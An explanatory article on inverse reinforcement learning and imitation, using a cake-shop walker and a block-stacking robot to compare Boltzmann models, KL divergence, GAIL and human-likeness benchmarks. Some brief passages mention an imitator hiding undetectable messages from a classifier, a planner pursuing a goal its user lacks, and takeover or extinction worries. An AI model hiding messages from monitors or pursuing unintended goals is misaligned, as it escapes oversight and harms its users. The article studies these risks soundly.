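# Specifying human-like behaviour and inferring human values: models of goals, planning and error

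## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a score for outcomes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In IRL, the behaviour is given and the score must be inferred. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem under this name in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates his version as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given records of its behaviour in varied circumstances, records of what it senses, and a model of its environment.

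The question behind inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is older than the name. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover a cost function by watching a controller that minimises it. A related field in economics, revealed preference theory, infers people's preferences from their purchases and trades. Most of that work studies single decisions, whereas IRL studies sequences in which an action changes which choices come up later.

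People forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge what they will enjoy, so anyone inferring a person's goals needs some account of how those goals lead to actions, including mistaken ones.

### A walk past a cake shop

A person walks home past a cake shop every evening. On many evenings they buy a slice, and once home they often say they regret it. This example recurs in later sections because it illustrates most of the difficulties in inferring goals.

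The standard formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). Its *states* are the situations the person can be in: outside the shop, at home after cake, or at home without cake. Its *actions* are what the person can do in each state. Outside the shop, they can buy cake or walk on. Its *transitions* give the probability of each next state for each state and action. In this example they are certain, so buying always leads to an evening at home after cake. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything else that matters, such as a skipped lunch, must be included in the state.

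A *policy* is a rule giving the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each situation. "Outside the shop, buy with probability 0.7" is a policy. It describes behaviour and contains no claim about wants. That claim sits in the *reward function* R, a numerical score for states or actions that stands for what the agent wants. Suppose buying cake scores 10 for the pleasure, an evening of regret scores −10, and everything else scores 0. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there:

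V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q* is that value when the agent acts optimally afterwards. With γ = 0.9, and treating each evening as separate, buying is worth 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = 1 and walking on is worth 0, so buying is slightly better. If the pleasure were 8 instead of 10, buying would be worth −1 and would be a mistake, but someone watching the purchase cannot see any of these numbers.

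### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

The paper that turned the question into algorithms was by Ng and Russell (2000), *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They set out to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior" in an MDP, and they began by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the condition for the case with finitely many states and rewards that depend on the state alone. Write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed action, Pₐ for the matrix under some alternative action a, I for the identity matrix, and R for the list of rewards. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative,

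(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the observed policy. The inequality therefore requires the next state to be at least as valuable, on average, after the observed action as after any other action.

Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and used heuristics to choose among the rewards that fit. They preferred rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards. The resulting problem is easy to solve by linear programming, but the behaviour supports the chosen reward no better than the rejected ones.

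Assuming that people are optimal causes a problem in the cake shop example. An optimal agent who sometimes buys and sometimes walks on, in the same state, must value the two actions equally, because otherwise it would always take the better one. Under this assumption, a walker who buys cake on seven evenings in ten must be indifferent between buying it and walking on.

### The likelihood is a model of the human

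Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions. They gave a small example with four states in which one observed policy makes sense whether the agent is after the first, the second or the third of three different states. Behaviour of that sort cannot settle on one reward, but Bayes' rule can still weigh the candidates:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) P(R).

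P(R) is the prior, the probability of each reward function before anyone observes the person's behaviour. It might be uniform, or it might give more probability to rewards that are close to zero in most states. P(behaviour | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if R were what the person wanted. Computing the likelihood requires an assumption about how a person who wants R behaves, so any likelihood is already a model of the human.

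Ramachandran and Amir assumed an agent that tries to maximise its total reward, sticks to one policy throughout, and picks better actions more often. The usual name for such an agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, after a distribution in physics with the same shape:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)), summing over all available actions a′.

The parameter β sets the noise level. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach optimality. If buying is worth 1 to the walker and walking on is worth 0, then at β = 1 the walker buys with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72/3.72, or about 73%.

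| Noise level | Buy (value 1) | Walk on (value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 73% | 27% |
| β = 3 | 95% | 5% |

Under this formula, worse mistakes are rarer. If buying were better by 5 instead of 1, the walker at β = 1 would pass the shop on fewer than one evening in a hundred. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived a probabilistic variant from the principle of maximum entropy. Cao and colleagues use another variant, in which the agent gets a small bonus for being unpredictable, which leads to the same exponential form with slightly different values inside it. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, write that most IRL algorithms rest on one of three models of behaviour (optimality, Boltzmann rationality or causal entropy maximisation), and that all three more or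 less assume people are noisily optimal.

This assumption strongly affects what we infer about the walker's reward. Suppose two candidate rewards, Treat and Slip, have equal prior probability. Under Treat, the pleasure is 10 and buying is worth 1. Under Slip, the pleasure is 8 and buying is worth −1. The walker buys on seven of ten evenings. Under a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, the odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of Treat. With β = 0.1, the same evenings give odds of only about 1.5 to 1.

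Now keep β = 1 but suppose that the walker, standing at the window, ignores the coming evening altogether and chooses on the pleasure alone. Both candidates then predict a purchase almost every time, so the three evenings of walking past are the surprising part, and they are more surprising the greater the pleasure. The odds come out at roughly 400 to 1 in favour of Slip. Neither candidate fits well under that model, but Bayes' rule only compares the candidates it has. The evenings and the prior were the same in both calculations, and the conclusion reversed because one assumption about how the walker chooses had changed. (Researchers have built proper models of short-sightedness and other particular biases.)

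The walker's saying that they regret the cake doesn't settle the matter, because saying so is also behaviour. It needs its own likelihood, an estimate of how often people who are glad they ate cake say they wish they hadn't, and that frequency is probably not small.

People seem to infer each other's goals from behaviour all the time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, open with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. An observer could explain this as noise (a low β), a change of mind, or an errand she has just finished. They built a Bayesian model for each explanation, all using approximately rational planning as the likelihood. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a maze and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. The model that allowed goals to change matched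 the ratings best. This is decent evidence about how people *interpret* behaviour in simple mazes, but much weaker evidence about how people behave. The cover story had also told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien on its way to a goal.

### Why not just copy the behaviour?

When the reward function is hard to infer, one could instead train an imitator, a system that produces the actions a human would produce in the same situation. An imitator of the walker would buy cake on seven evenings out of ten. For some purposes, imitation is enough. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, without recovering that function.

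A system that imitates a demonstrator reproduces their errors along with their skill. A system that had instead learned how the walker weighs pleasure against regret could plan the evening better than the walker does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list outperforming the demonstrator among the reasons for learning a reward, along with interpretability and transfer to new environments.

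Transfer is perhaps the more familiar reason, at least to economists. Suppose the shop starts delivering. The walker's old policy doesn't cover deliveries, but a reward function still applies, and one can compute a new policy from it. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique, which holds that people's decision rules change when the rules around them change, so patterns fitted to behaviour under the old rules mispredict behaviour under the new ones. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a Tobin tax on financial trades. Knowing how investors trade today is not enough to predict the tax's effect, because that depends on what they want from trading.

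There is less reason to recover the exact reward when the transitions and discount factor are fixed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, under these conditions, any reward that fits a Boltzmann-type agent's behaviour ranks alternative policies correctly. The logarithm of the observed choice probabilities is one such reward. For the walker, this gives a reward of log 0.7 for buying and log 0.3 for walking on, which only restates the behaviour. The guarantee no longer holds if the transitions or discount factor change, and it also depends on the walker choosing as the model assumes.

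### Which ambiguities more observation removes

Even with the right model of choice, different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classified the causes for optimal agents whose rewards depend only on the state. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. A constant reward can also never be ruled out, because it makes any behaviour optimal in any environment. Amin and Singh call these ambiguities *representational* and regard them as superficial. One can remove them by fixing a scale and assuming that the reward is not constant.

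They call what remains *experimental*, and here new environments help. They describe an agent in a grid of squares that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Another square, y, lies on some of those paths, so nobody can tell from the original grid whether the agent also likes y or merely passes through it. If an experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that y has a reward of its own and roughly how it compares with x. An experimenter who could set the transitions freely would need few such trials, because the number grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error. The experimenter finds the best and worst states by offering the agent direct choices between pairs, then offers it each remaining state against a gamble between the best and worst, adjusting the odds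 until the agent is nearly indifferent.

Behaviour reveals slightly more about reward if the agent is Boltzmann-rational. A constant reward would make such an agent choose at random, so a policy that favours some actions rules it out. The scale of the reward can also be recovered if β is known; otherwise, only the product of β and the reward can be. For example, if an agent buys on 70% of evenings, β times the difference in reward between buying and walking on is about 0.85. That could reflect a strong preference with a low β or a weak preference with a high β.

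*Potential shaping*, which is harder to see, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. What is added on entering a state is in effect subtracted on leaving it, so over a whole path the changes cancel, apart from a starting term that no action can affect. If Φ is −10 for the evening after cake and 0 everywhere else, the pleasure of buying drops from 10 to 1, the regret goes from −10 to 0, and buying is still worth exactly 1. The walker with strong pleasure and strong regret therefore acts just like one who mildly enjoys cake and never regrets it.

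Whether more environments expose the difference depends on which variables the reward can use. If it can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, changing the environment alone will never reveal shaping, because Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies under every possible set of transitions. If the reward must be the same function of state and action in every environment, changing the environment can reveal shaping. Suppose a new recipe means that cake leads to a regretful evening only half the time. Buying is now worth 5.5 to the regretful walker and still 1 to the mild one, so at β = 1 the first buys almost every evening and the second still buys on 73% of evenings.

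Cao and colleagues generalised this to Boltzmann-type agents. A single policy leaves one free number in the reward for each state, while policies from two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, usually determine the reward up to an added constant. Rolland and colleagues expressed "sufficiently different" as a condition on the rank of a matrix, which can be checked directly. They also found that if part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does, observing more agents will never identify the full reward. The walker's choices don't affect whether it rains, for example, so they may never reveal whether the walker likes rain.

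All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. The results about two environments also assume that the reward is the same in both, which is a strong assumption for two people, or even for one person in two different years. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a further ambiguity when the first assumption is dropped. If the agent may be irrational in unknown ways, the observer has to divide its behaviour between a reward and a planner (everything that leads from the reward to the policy, errors included), and watching the agent in more environments may not settle how to divide it. One observer can think that the walker likes cake and complains afterwards, while another thinks that the walker wants to give it up and keeps failing, and both can correctly predict what the walker does every evening, on this street or any other.

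## What it means for a machine to act like a human

To act like the cake-shop walker, a machine has to buy cake in the same situations, not just as often. Suppose the walker never stops at the shop when a friend is with them. A machine that bought cake on a random seven evenings in ten would buy it as often as the walker does, but it would sometimes buy it when a friend was there.

People who write about human-like machines use at least three standards. *Full matching* requires the machine to take each action in each situation with the same probability as the person. *Feature matching* requires only that chosen measurements match the person's on average. For someone who walks to a shop to buy cake, these might be cakes per week or minutes spent walking. *Goal matching* requires the machine to pursue the person's goal by means the person might use. If the shop were shut, a goal-matching machine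 might buy a slice somewhere else, even if the person had never done so.

Goal matching needs a reward function, and a decision about which of the walker's habits belong to the goal and which to the way they pursue it. Full matching seems to need neither, which is a large part of its appeal. (Whether a good imitator ends up modelling goals and plans anyway is a separate question.)

### Putting a person in the machine's situation

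All three standards compare the machine with a person in the same situation, but no person is ever in the situation of a robot arm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, deals with this in *Against mimicry* by imagining the person operating the machine by remote control. (The article appeared on Arbital, a former website for explanatory articles, many of them on AI alignment.) The person still does whatever serves their interests, but their outputs have the same format as the machine's. Asking what a person would do in the machine's situation then means asking what a person at its controls would do.

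The operator will know things that the machine's sensors don't record. Christiano proposes that the machine predict the operator's behaviour from the sensor readings alone. If the walker buys cake mainly after bad days at work, and the sensors record nothing about work, the best available prediction is still 70%. Operators may also be clumsy. Robot controllers already do things that a person steering the robot by hand would find very difficult, so Christiano suggests imitating a person who has help from another AI system, such as one that handles basic movements.

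Some robotics researchers collect data in much this way. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) filmed people doing tasks by hand and paired each video with a recording of a two-armed robot that a person steered through the task in virtual reality.

Remote control also changes what the person experiences, though. A walker who steers a shopping robot from the sofa can't smell the cake and might buy it less often. Records of evening walks would then describe the wrong policy to copy, and the data should come from people operating the robot instead. This matters less for feature matching, as long as each feature means the same thing for person and machine. For goal matching, designers must also decide whether the walker's goal of enjoying cake becomes the goal that *the walker* enjoys cake, since a machine doesn't eat. Presumably it does, but they can't determine that from records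 of the walker's evenings.

### The robot that can only stack slowly

Christiano sees merit in a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would. But most realistic machines can't match people exactly in any rich domain, so somebody has to decide which inexact copy is best.

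Christiano's example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds. In the other 5% of trials, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the human does.

A trial can therefore end in a fast stack, a slow stack or a failure. The human's probabilities for these are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. The robot's are 0, p and 1 − p, and its designers want the p that makes it most like the human. A standard way to compare two probability distributions is the KL divergence:

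KL(A‖B) = Σ A(x) ln( A(x) / B(x) ), summing over outcomes x.

KL(A‖B) is zero when A and B are identical, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. If the robot always fails, KL(robot‖human) = 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the robot stacks slowly with any probability p above zero, the sum contains p ln(p/0), which is infinite. This order therefore ranks the robot that always fails above every other robot. The other order, KL(human‖robot), can't rank the robots because it is infinite for all of them. The robot never stacks fast, so the sum contains 0.95 ln(0.95/0) whatever p is.

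| Robot's behaviour | Chance of doing the same as the human | KL(robot‖human) | KL(human‖robot) | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | ∞ | 0.59 |
| Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | 0.25% | ∞ | ∞ | 0.66 |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | ∞ | ∞ | 0.69 |

The last column gives the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, so it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The useless robot also scores better on this measure.

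The infinities are not what drives this result. Suppose the human stacks slowly in one trial out of a thousand. KL(robot‖human) is now finite for every p, and the best copy stacks slowly in about 2% of trials and fails in the rest. (The order KL(robot‖human) also appears in penalties that hold an agent near an imitator.)

Christiano adds that the robot is hardest to distinguish from the human if it always fails, but this depends on the measure. A judge who sees one trial and guesses as well as possible is right 97.5% of the time, whether the robot always fails or stacks slowly in 95% of trials. However, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human's behaviour is lower when the robot always fails, which supports Christiano's claim.

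People want this robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the human never does. The copycat's safety guarantee would therefore apply only to a robot that was useless for this task.

Christiano suggests a partial remedy in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The human completes the task while trying to pass for the machine, the machine tries to pass for the human, and an evaluator tries to tell them apart. In the blocks example, the human would learn to stack the blocks in 10 seconds, and the robot could then copy the human. This method works only for tasks that both can do in the same way, so it would fail for movement if the human could only walk and the machine could only crawl.

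### Whether predicting the human is enough

In the forum discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, the AI researcher Michael Cohen defended imitation. His opening post proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and recording what they type. Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything between them is an observation. A learner then picks the policy that is most probable given the record, from a set that includes the true policy. The designers freeze the chosen policy once they are satisfied with it.

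Cohen did not see why Christiano's case should count against this. An approximately ideal sequence predictor minimises the KL divergence from the human policy to the imitator's, which amounts to ordinary Bayesian updating. With too few samples or a poor approximation, the predictor could fail as the block-stacking robot does, but it would learn every human ability that it *can* learn. Cohen called wanting the blocks stacked anyway "just a wish for safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and accepted that a more capable method will be better than imitation if somebody can make it safe.

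Cohen's set-up avoids the worst of the block-stacking case, because a computer can produce any keystrokes that a person can. But it may be unable to work out which ones to produce. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, gives a Sudoku example in Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, in which humans always solve the puzzle and the machine can't. In a slight variation, the human solves 95% of puzzles and types "I give up" on the rest. A machine trained to predict the human's text should give up 5% of the time and otherwise fill in a grid, nearly always wrongly, because a filled grid is the likely answer and the machine can't find the right one. A machine trained to fool a judge who checks the grids should give up every time. Training the machine to predict avoids the robot's particular failure here, but the machine then usually presents a wrong grid as a solution.

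In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) later replied to six arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause human extinction. Their defence is about how dangerous imitators are, whereas the block-stacking case is mostly about how useful they are.

Another participant in the forum discussion worried that a predictor of people would waste effort, since it has to model their irrelevant quirks, including errors that come from human physiology, and has no obvious way to concentrate on what matters. Cohen answered that it only has to model people in the scenarios they will actually be in. That reduces the work, but the predictor still has to model every quirk within those scenarios.

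### Scoring some aspects of behaviour more than others

Training by prediction requires a rule for scoring forecasts. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic rule pays ln q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If the true probabilities are p, the average score is

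Σ p(x) ln q(x) = Σ p(x) ln p(x) − KL(p‖q).

The forecast affects only the last term, which is smallest when q = p. For the walker, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average and a forecast of 90% scores −0.76. A rule that gave a score of q(x) would be improper, because the average score would be 0.58 for the 70% forecast and 0.70 for a forecast that a purchase is certain. An imitator trained on this rule would buy cake every evening. The rule rewards the chance of doing the same thing as the human, and that chance is also one of the measures that favour the robot that always fails.

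In Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, Taylor proposes scoring rules that emphasise the aspects of behaviour the designers care about. The simplest is *moment matching*, which copies the averages of chosen quantities, called moments. Suppose a human answers questions by writing down a number. The predictor outputs a bell curve for each question, training rewards curves that give high probability to the human's answers, and the imitator draws its own answer from the curve. The imitator therefore copies only the mean and variance of the human's answers. If the human says 20 half the time and 40 half the time, the imitator will mostly say something near 30, which the human never says.

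Taylor's more elaborate method is a variant of inverse reinforcement learning. The predictor outputs a reward function, for instance a weighted sum of features of each state. A noisy planner turns that reward into behaviour, and the predictor scores well if the planner gives high probability to what the human did. To imitate the human, the machine runs the noisy planner on the predicted reward. Taylor interprets this as moment matching, although it looks like goal matching. The moments are how often the human moves between states with different features. The reward function serves to reproduce those frequencies and need not be what the human wants.

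Selective scoring can help the block-stacking robot. If the only feature scored is whether the blocks end up stacked, the robot matches the human by stacking slowly in 95% of trials and failing in 5%. Those failures are still deliberate, because the human's average includes failures.

Designers can also add scores, since the sum of two proper scoring rules is proper. For example, they could reward an imitator both for the probability it gives to the human's exact actions and for matching selected averages. Taylor is unsure how safe any selective metric is, because a machine that does a task differently from a human may do it in a dangerous way.

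### Why maximum-entropy IRL matches averages

The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues links a noisy planner to matched averages. Each path ζ through the environment has feature counts f_ζ, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and f̃ is the average of these counts over the observed paths. Many probability distributions over paths have these averages. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out, to avoid adding preferences beyond those the averages imply.

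When actions have certain results, this means maximising −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) while keeping Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, θ for the features and μ for the total:

−Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f_ζ − f̃) + μ(Σ P(ζ) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives −ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + μ = 0, and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with a higher θ·f_ζ are exponentially more likely, just as if θ·f_ζ were the path's total reward and the traveller were noisily pursuing it. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly interpret the multipliers as the weights of a reward function.

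To find θ, one maximises the average log probability of the observed paths:

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ), with gradient f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ.

The gradient is the human's feature averages minus the model's. It is zero at the maximum, so the averages match there. The derivation does not assume that the human is pursuing a reward. If the human does have one, and it is a weighted sum of the same features, then equal averages guarantee that the imitator earns as much reward as the human, even if θ is wrong.

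The method needs a correction when actions have uncertain results. The entropy of whole paths then includes the randomness of the world, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable and possibly risky outcomes. Gleave and Toyer use *causal entropy* instead, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them. (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had a more mundane problem too: *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that its published algorithm doesn't always compute the feature averages exactly.)

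### Features nobody listed

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route with 22 counts, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared about 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. This suggests that the counts capture some of what influences taxi drivers' choices, but they omit other possible influences, such as potholes or a street where a driver was once robbed. The model gives equal probability to any two routes with the same counts between the same places, even if a driver strongly prefers one.

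The guarantee of equal reward holds only for rewards built from the listed features. If the list for the walker includes cakes and minutes but not friends, an imitator can match every listed average exactly and still stop for cake in the middle of a conversation with a friend. If the walker cares more about the friend than the cake, the imitator does badly by the walker's own standards, and comparing the listed averages would not reveal this.

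A longer list of features causes other problems. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano notes that Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method reproduces "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. The list may also include features that the learner cannot match. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. The algorithm may learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". The learner may then keep trying to collect stars and score very little, even if it could have scored as well as the human.

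Something similar happens with the blocks. Suppose a failure takes 3 seconds for both human and robot, and the designers add each trial's duration, in seconds, to the features. The robot can't match both averages, because every slow success makes its trials longer than the human's. If the designers follow the gradient above anyway, with equal step sizes, the reward for stacking and the penalty for slowness both grow without limit, and the robot settles at stacking the blocks in about 2% of trials. If they measure duration in minutes, it settles at about 94%. Whether the robot is useful therefore depends on the choice of units, which nobody would think of as a judgement about human-likeness.

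### Letting a classifier find the differences

Designers can train a classifier to find whatever distinguishes the machine from the human, instead of listing the differences by hand. The best-known method of this kind is GAIL, introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). The classifier learns to tell the learner's states and actions from the expert's, and the learner trains to fool it. At the ideal solution, the learner minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its *occupancy measure* (how often it visits each combination of state and action) and the expert's. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) classes GAIL as fundamentally an imitation algorithm, because it constrains where the policy goes but doesn't require estimates of the value of actions to be consistent from one step to the next.

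GAIL solves the problem of unlisted features only for features the classifier can detect. Taylor's example is a machine that copies a human's photos of cat drawings and hides messages in them. If the classifier can't detect the messages, training won't remove them. According to Taylor, scoring by log probability avoids this problem, but the score doesn't show when a model is bad in absolute terms, whereas a classifier that can check a Sudoku grid does. A classifier also doesn't help when the machine can't do what the human does. In the block-stacking case, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is lowest for the robot that always fails.

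### Measuring human-likeness in trained agents

Recent experiments show how much these standards can differ. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control a simulated robot hand. They distilled human demonstrations into a small set of short movements and let the agent choose among those movements to earn the task's reward. The designers therefore specify the goal and use the demonstrations to guide the agent towards a human way of pursuing it. Their similarity scores are 0 for a random agent and 1 for an agent as close to the human demonstrations as those demonstrations are to each other.

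On a nail-hammering task, one of these agents scored 0.92 for action similarity but never succeeded. An ordinary agent scored 0.37 and succeeded every time. The best compromise scored 0.94 and succeeded in 56% of trials. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can hammer in the nail. This is a milder form of the block-stacking problem.

Guo and colleagues also showed 19 people pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and asked which was human. People mistook the best new agent for the human 39% of the time, compared with 24% for the same algorithm without human movements. Guessing would give 50%. In a follow-up with 22 evaluators, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) reports that evaluators performed close to chance against the strongest agents on a pen-twirling task,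 often finding no reliable cue. This result depends partly on how much people can see in a short video of a hand.

For text, *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training a language model to write as a particular user would. One rewards the probability the model gives to the user's real reply, another rewards replies similar in content to the real one, and the third rewards replies that an AI judge can't distinguish from the user's. Wang and colleagues favour the third because the same person could say many different things in the same context. The judge scores each pair of replies from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning that the model's reply looks much more likely to be the real one. They count any score above 5 as 5, because in early experiments the model had learned to write replies that seemed more human than the user's own.

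They then asked people to pick the real user's reply. In chat conversations, people chose the reply from the model trained against the judge 57% of the time, give or take 5 points, and the reply from the model trained for similar content 50% of the time. On Reddit discussions, they chose the first model's reply 50% of the time and the second's 52%. Wang and colleagues treat a higher figure as better, but under full matching the ideal is 50%, so the 57% in chat is a small departure from human behaviour, of the kind the cap was meant to prevent.

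In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a robot watches a video of a person doing a task and then has to do it in its own scene. The scene differs from the video by one of four degrees, and the robot isn't told which. Suppose the person makes tea with a tea bag. If the robot has the same objects in the same places, it can copy the motion. If the objects are rearranged, it must bring them to the same final state by a different movement. If it has loose tea leaves instead of a bag, it must carry out the same task with different materials. If it has only matcha powder, it has only the person's purpose to guide it.

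Four systems trained on ten demonstrations of each task succeeded in about 40% of real-world trials in the first three kinds of scene and 29% in the last. The best system's success rate fell from 56% to 29% when it had to use a different kind of object. Human evaluators scored the trials and had to judge for themselves how much of the demonstration the robot could still have reproduced. The benchmark's designers had also decided in advance that matcha serves the purpose of the person making tea. Matcha would suit someone who wanted any hot drink but not someone who dislikes it, even though both people would have made the same video.

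## Whether predicting people requires a model of their goals and planning

A machine can predict what the walker will do on an ordinary evening by counting past purchases. If the shop moved two streets away, the machine would also need a rough estimate of how much the walker wants the cake and how far ahead they think.

IssaRice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, quotes the general claim that a system that can predict people must be using "some kind of consequentialist machinery", meaning a process that selects its outputs based on what they would lead to, as a planner does. If this is right, training an imitator still raises the questions about goals and planning, but they now apply to the imitator's internal workings, where goals and planning are harder to see.

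### Soares's argument

Jessica Taylor gives a more detailed version, paraphrasing Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory. It concerns a system that predicts a person making plans.

1. Nobody should rely on such a system without some account of why it predicts well.
2. It might have learned a physical model of the person and be simulating them. This would take far too much computation, so real predictors are unlikely to work this way.
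3. A more plausible account is that it works out what the person is aiming for, makes its own plan for reaching the same goal, and predicts that the person will do likewise.
4. To be confident that this will work, its designers need to understand how it plans.

The fourth step is demanding because the theory of good planning is unfinished, with open problems in decision theory and in logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts one hasn't yet worked out). A predictor that plans would also need an answer to some of these problems, even if nobody chose it.

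In the exchange that followed, nobody defended physical simulation, but one participant objected that the argument ignores the options between simulating a person's body and planning on their behalf. The participant argued that a rough model of how someone thinks can still predict most of what they do. Forecasting systems learn to predict the weather without a built-in weather module, so a system might learn to predict planners without a built-in planning module. The participant added that people plan with their own neural networks, which suggests that planning can be learned.

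Soares answered a similar comparison with computer vision by arguing that recognising an object doesn't need a long chain of thought, so a network with a fixed number of layers can do it, and that people do it with similar machinery. Soares also argued that mistaking one object for another is less dangerous than planning towards the wrong goal.

### One minute of thought and two weeks of research

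Taylor's own reply was that people choose what to think about. Someone facing a hard mathematics question uses quick pattern recognition to pick a strategy, thinks for a while, and uses the result to decide what to think about next. A system that predicts their answer may also have to break the question into useful parts. Suppose a solution takes six steps, with ten possible lines of thought at each. A predictor that tries everything has a million combinations to check, but one that can narrow each step to two promising lines has only 64.

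Taylor argues that by the time a predictor can predict a person well, it plans its own thinking at least as competently as the person plans theirs. Its intermediate steps may look nothing like the person's.

The case for modelling a person's goals and planning depends on how long the person thinks. Taylor finds the need for such a model clear when an answer takes two weeks, but less clear when it takes a minute, because shallow pattern recognition might be enough. Paul Christiano mentions a rule of thumb that puts the limit of pattern recognition much lower, at whatever a person can do in about a tenth of a second. A minute is 600 times as long, so a wide range of cases remains in doubt.

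Weather forecasting is one of the easier cases. Taylor thinks a very good forecaster would also plan a little, for instance by deciding to simulate the clouds over an important region in detail. But a simple learned rule for making such decisions would probably be enough for decent forecasts. Taylor doesn't expect such a rule to be enough for predicting someone who does original research for more than an hour.

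The two sides turned out to agree on more than they had thought, because Taylor accepted that a learned system could acquire planning without anyone building it in or understanding how it works. They still disagreed about whether people need to understand planning to train *safe* predictors. Taylor was not fully convinced that they do, but was trying to state the argument for it at its strongest.

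### A competent plan for the wrong goal

A system that copied its user exactly would be about as harmless as the user, but Taylor worries about a predictor that is good at planning and only mediocre at inferring goals. It could do well throughout its training and then, in a new situation, produce a plan that works very well for a goal the user doesn't have.

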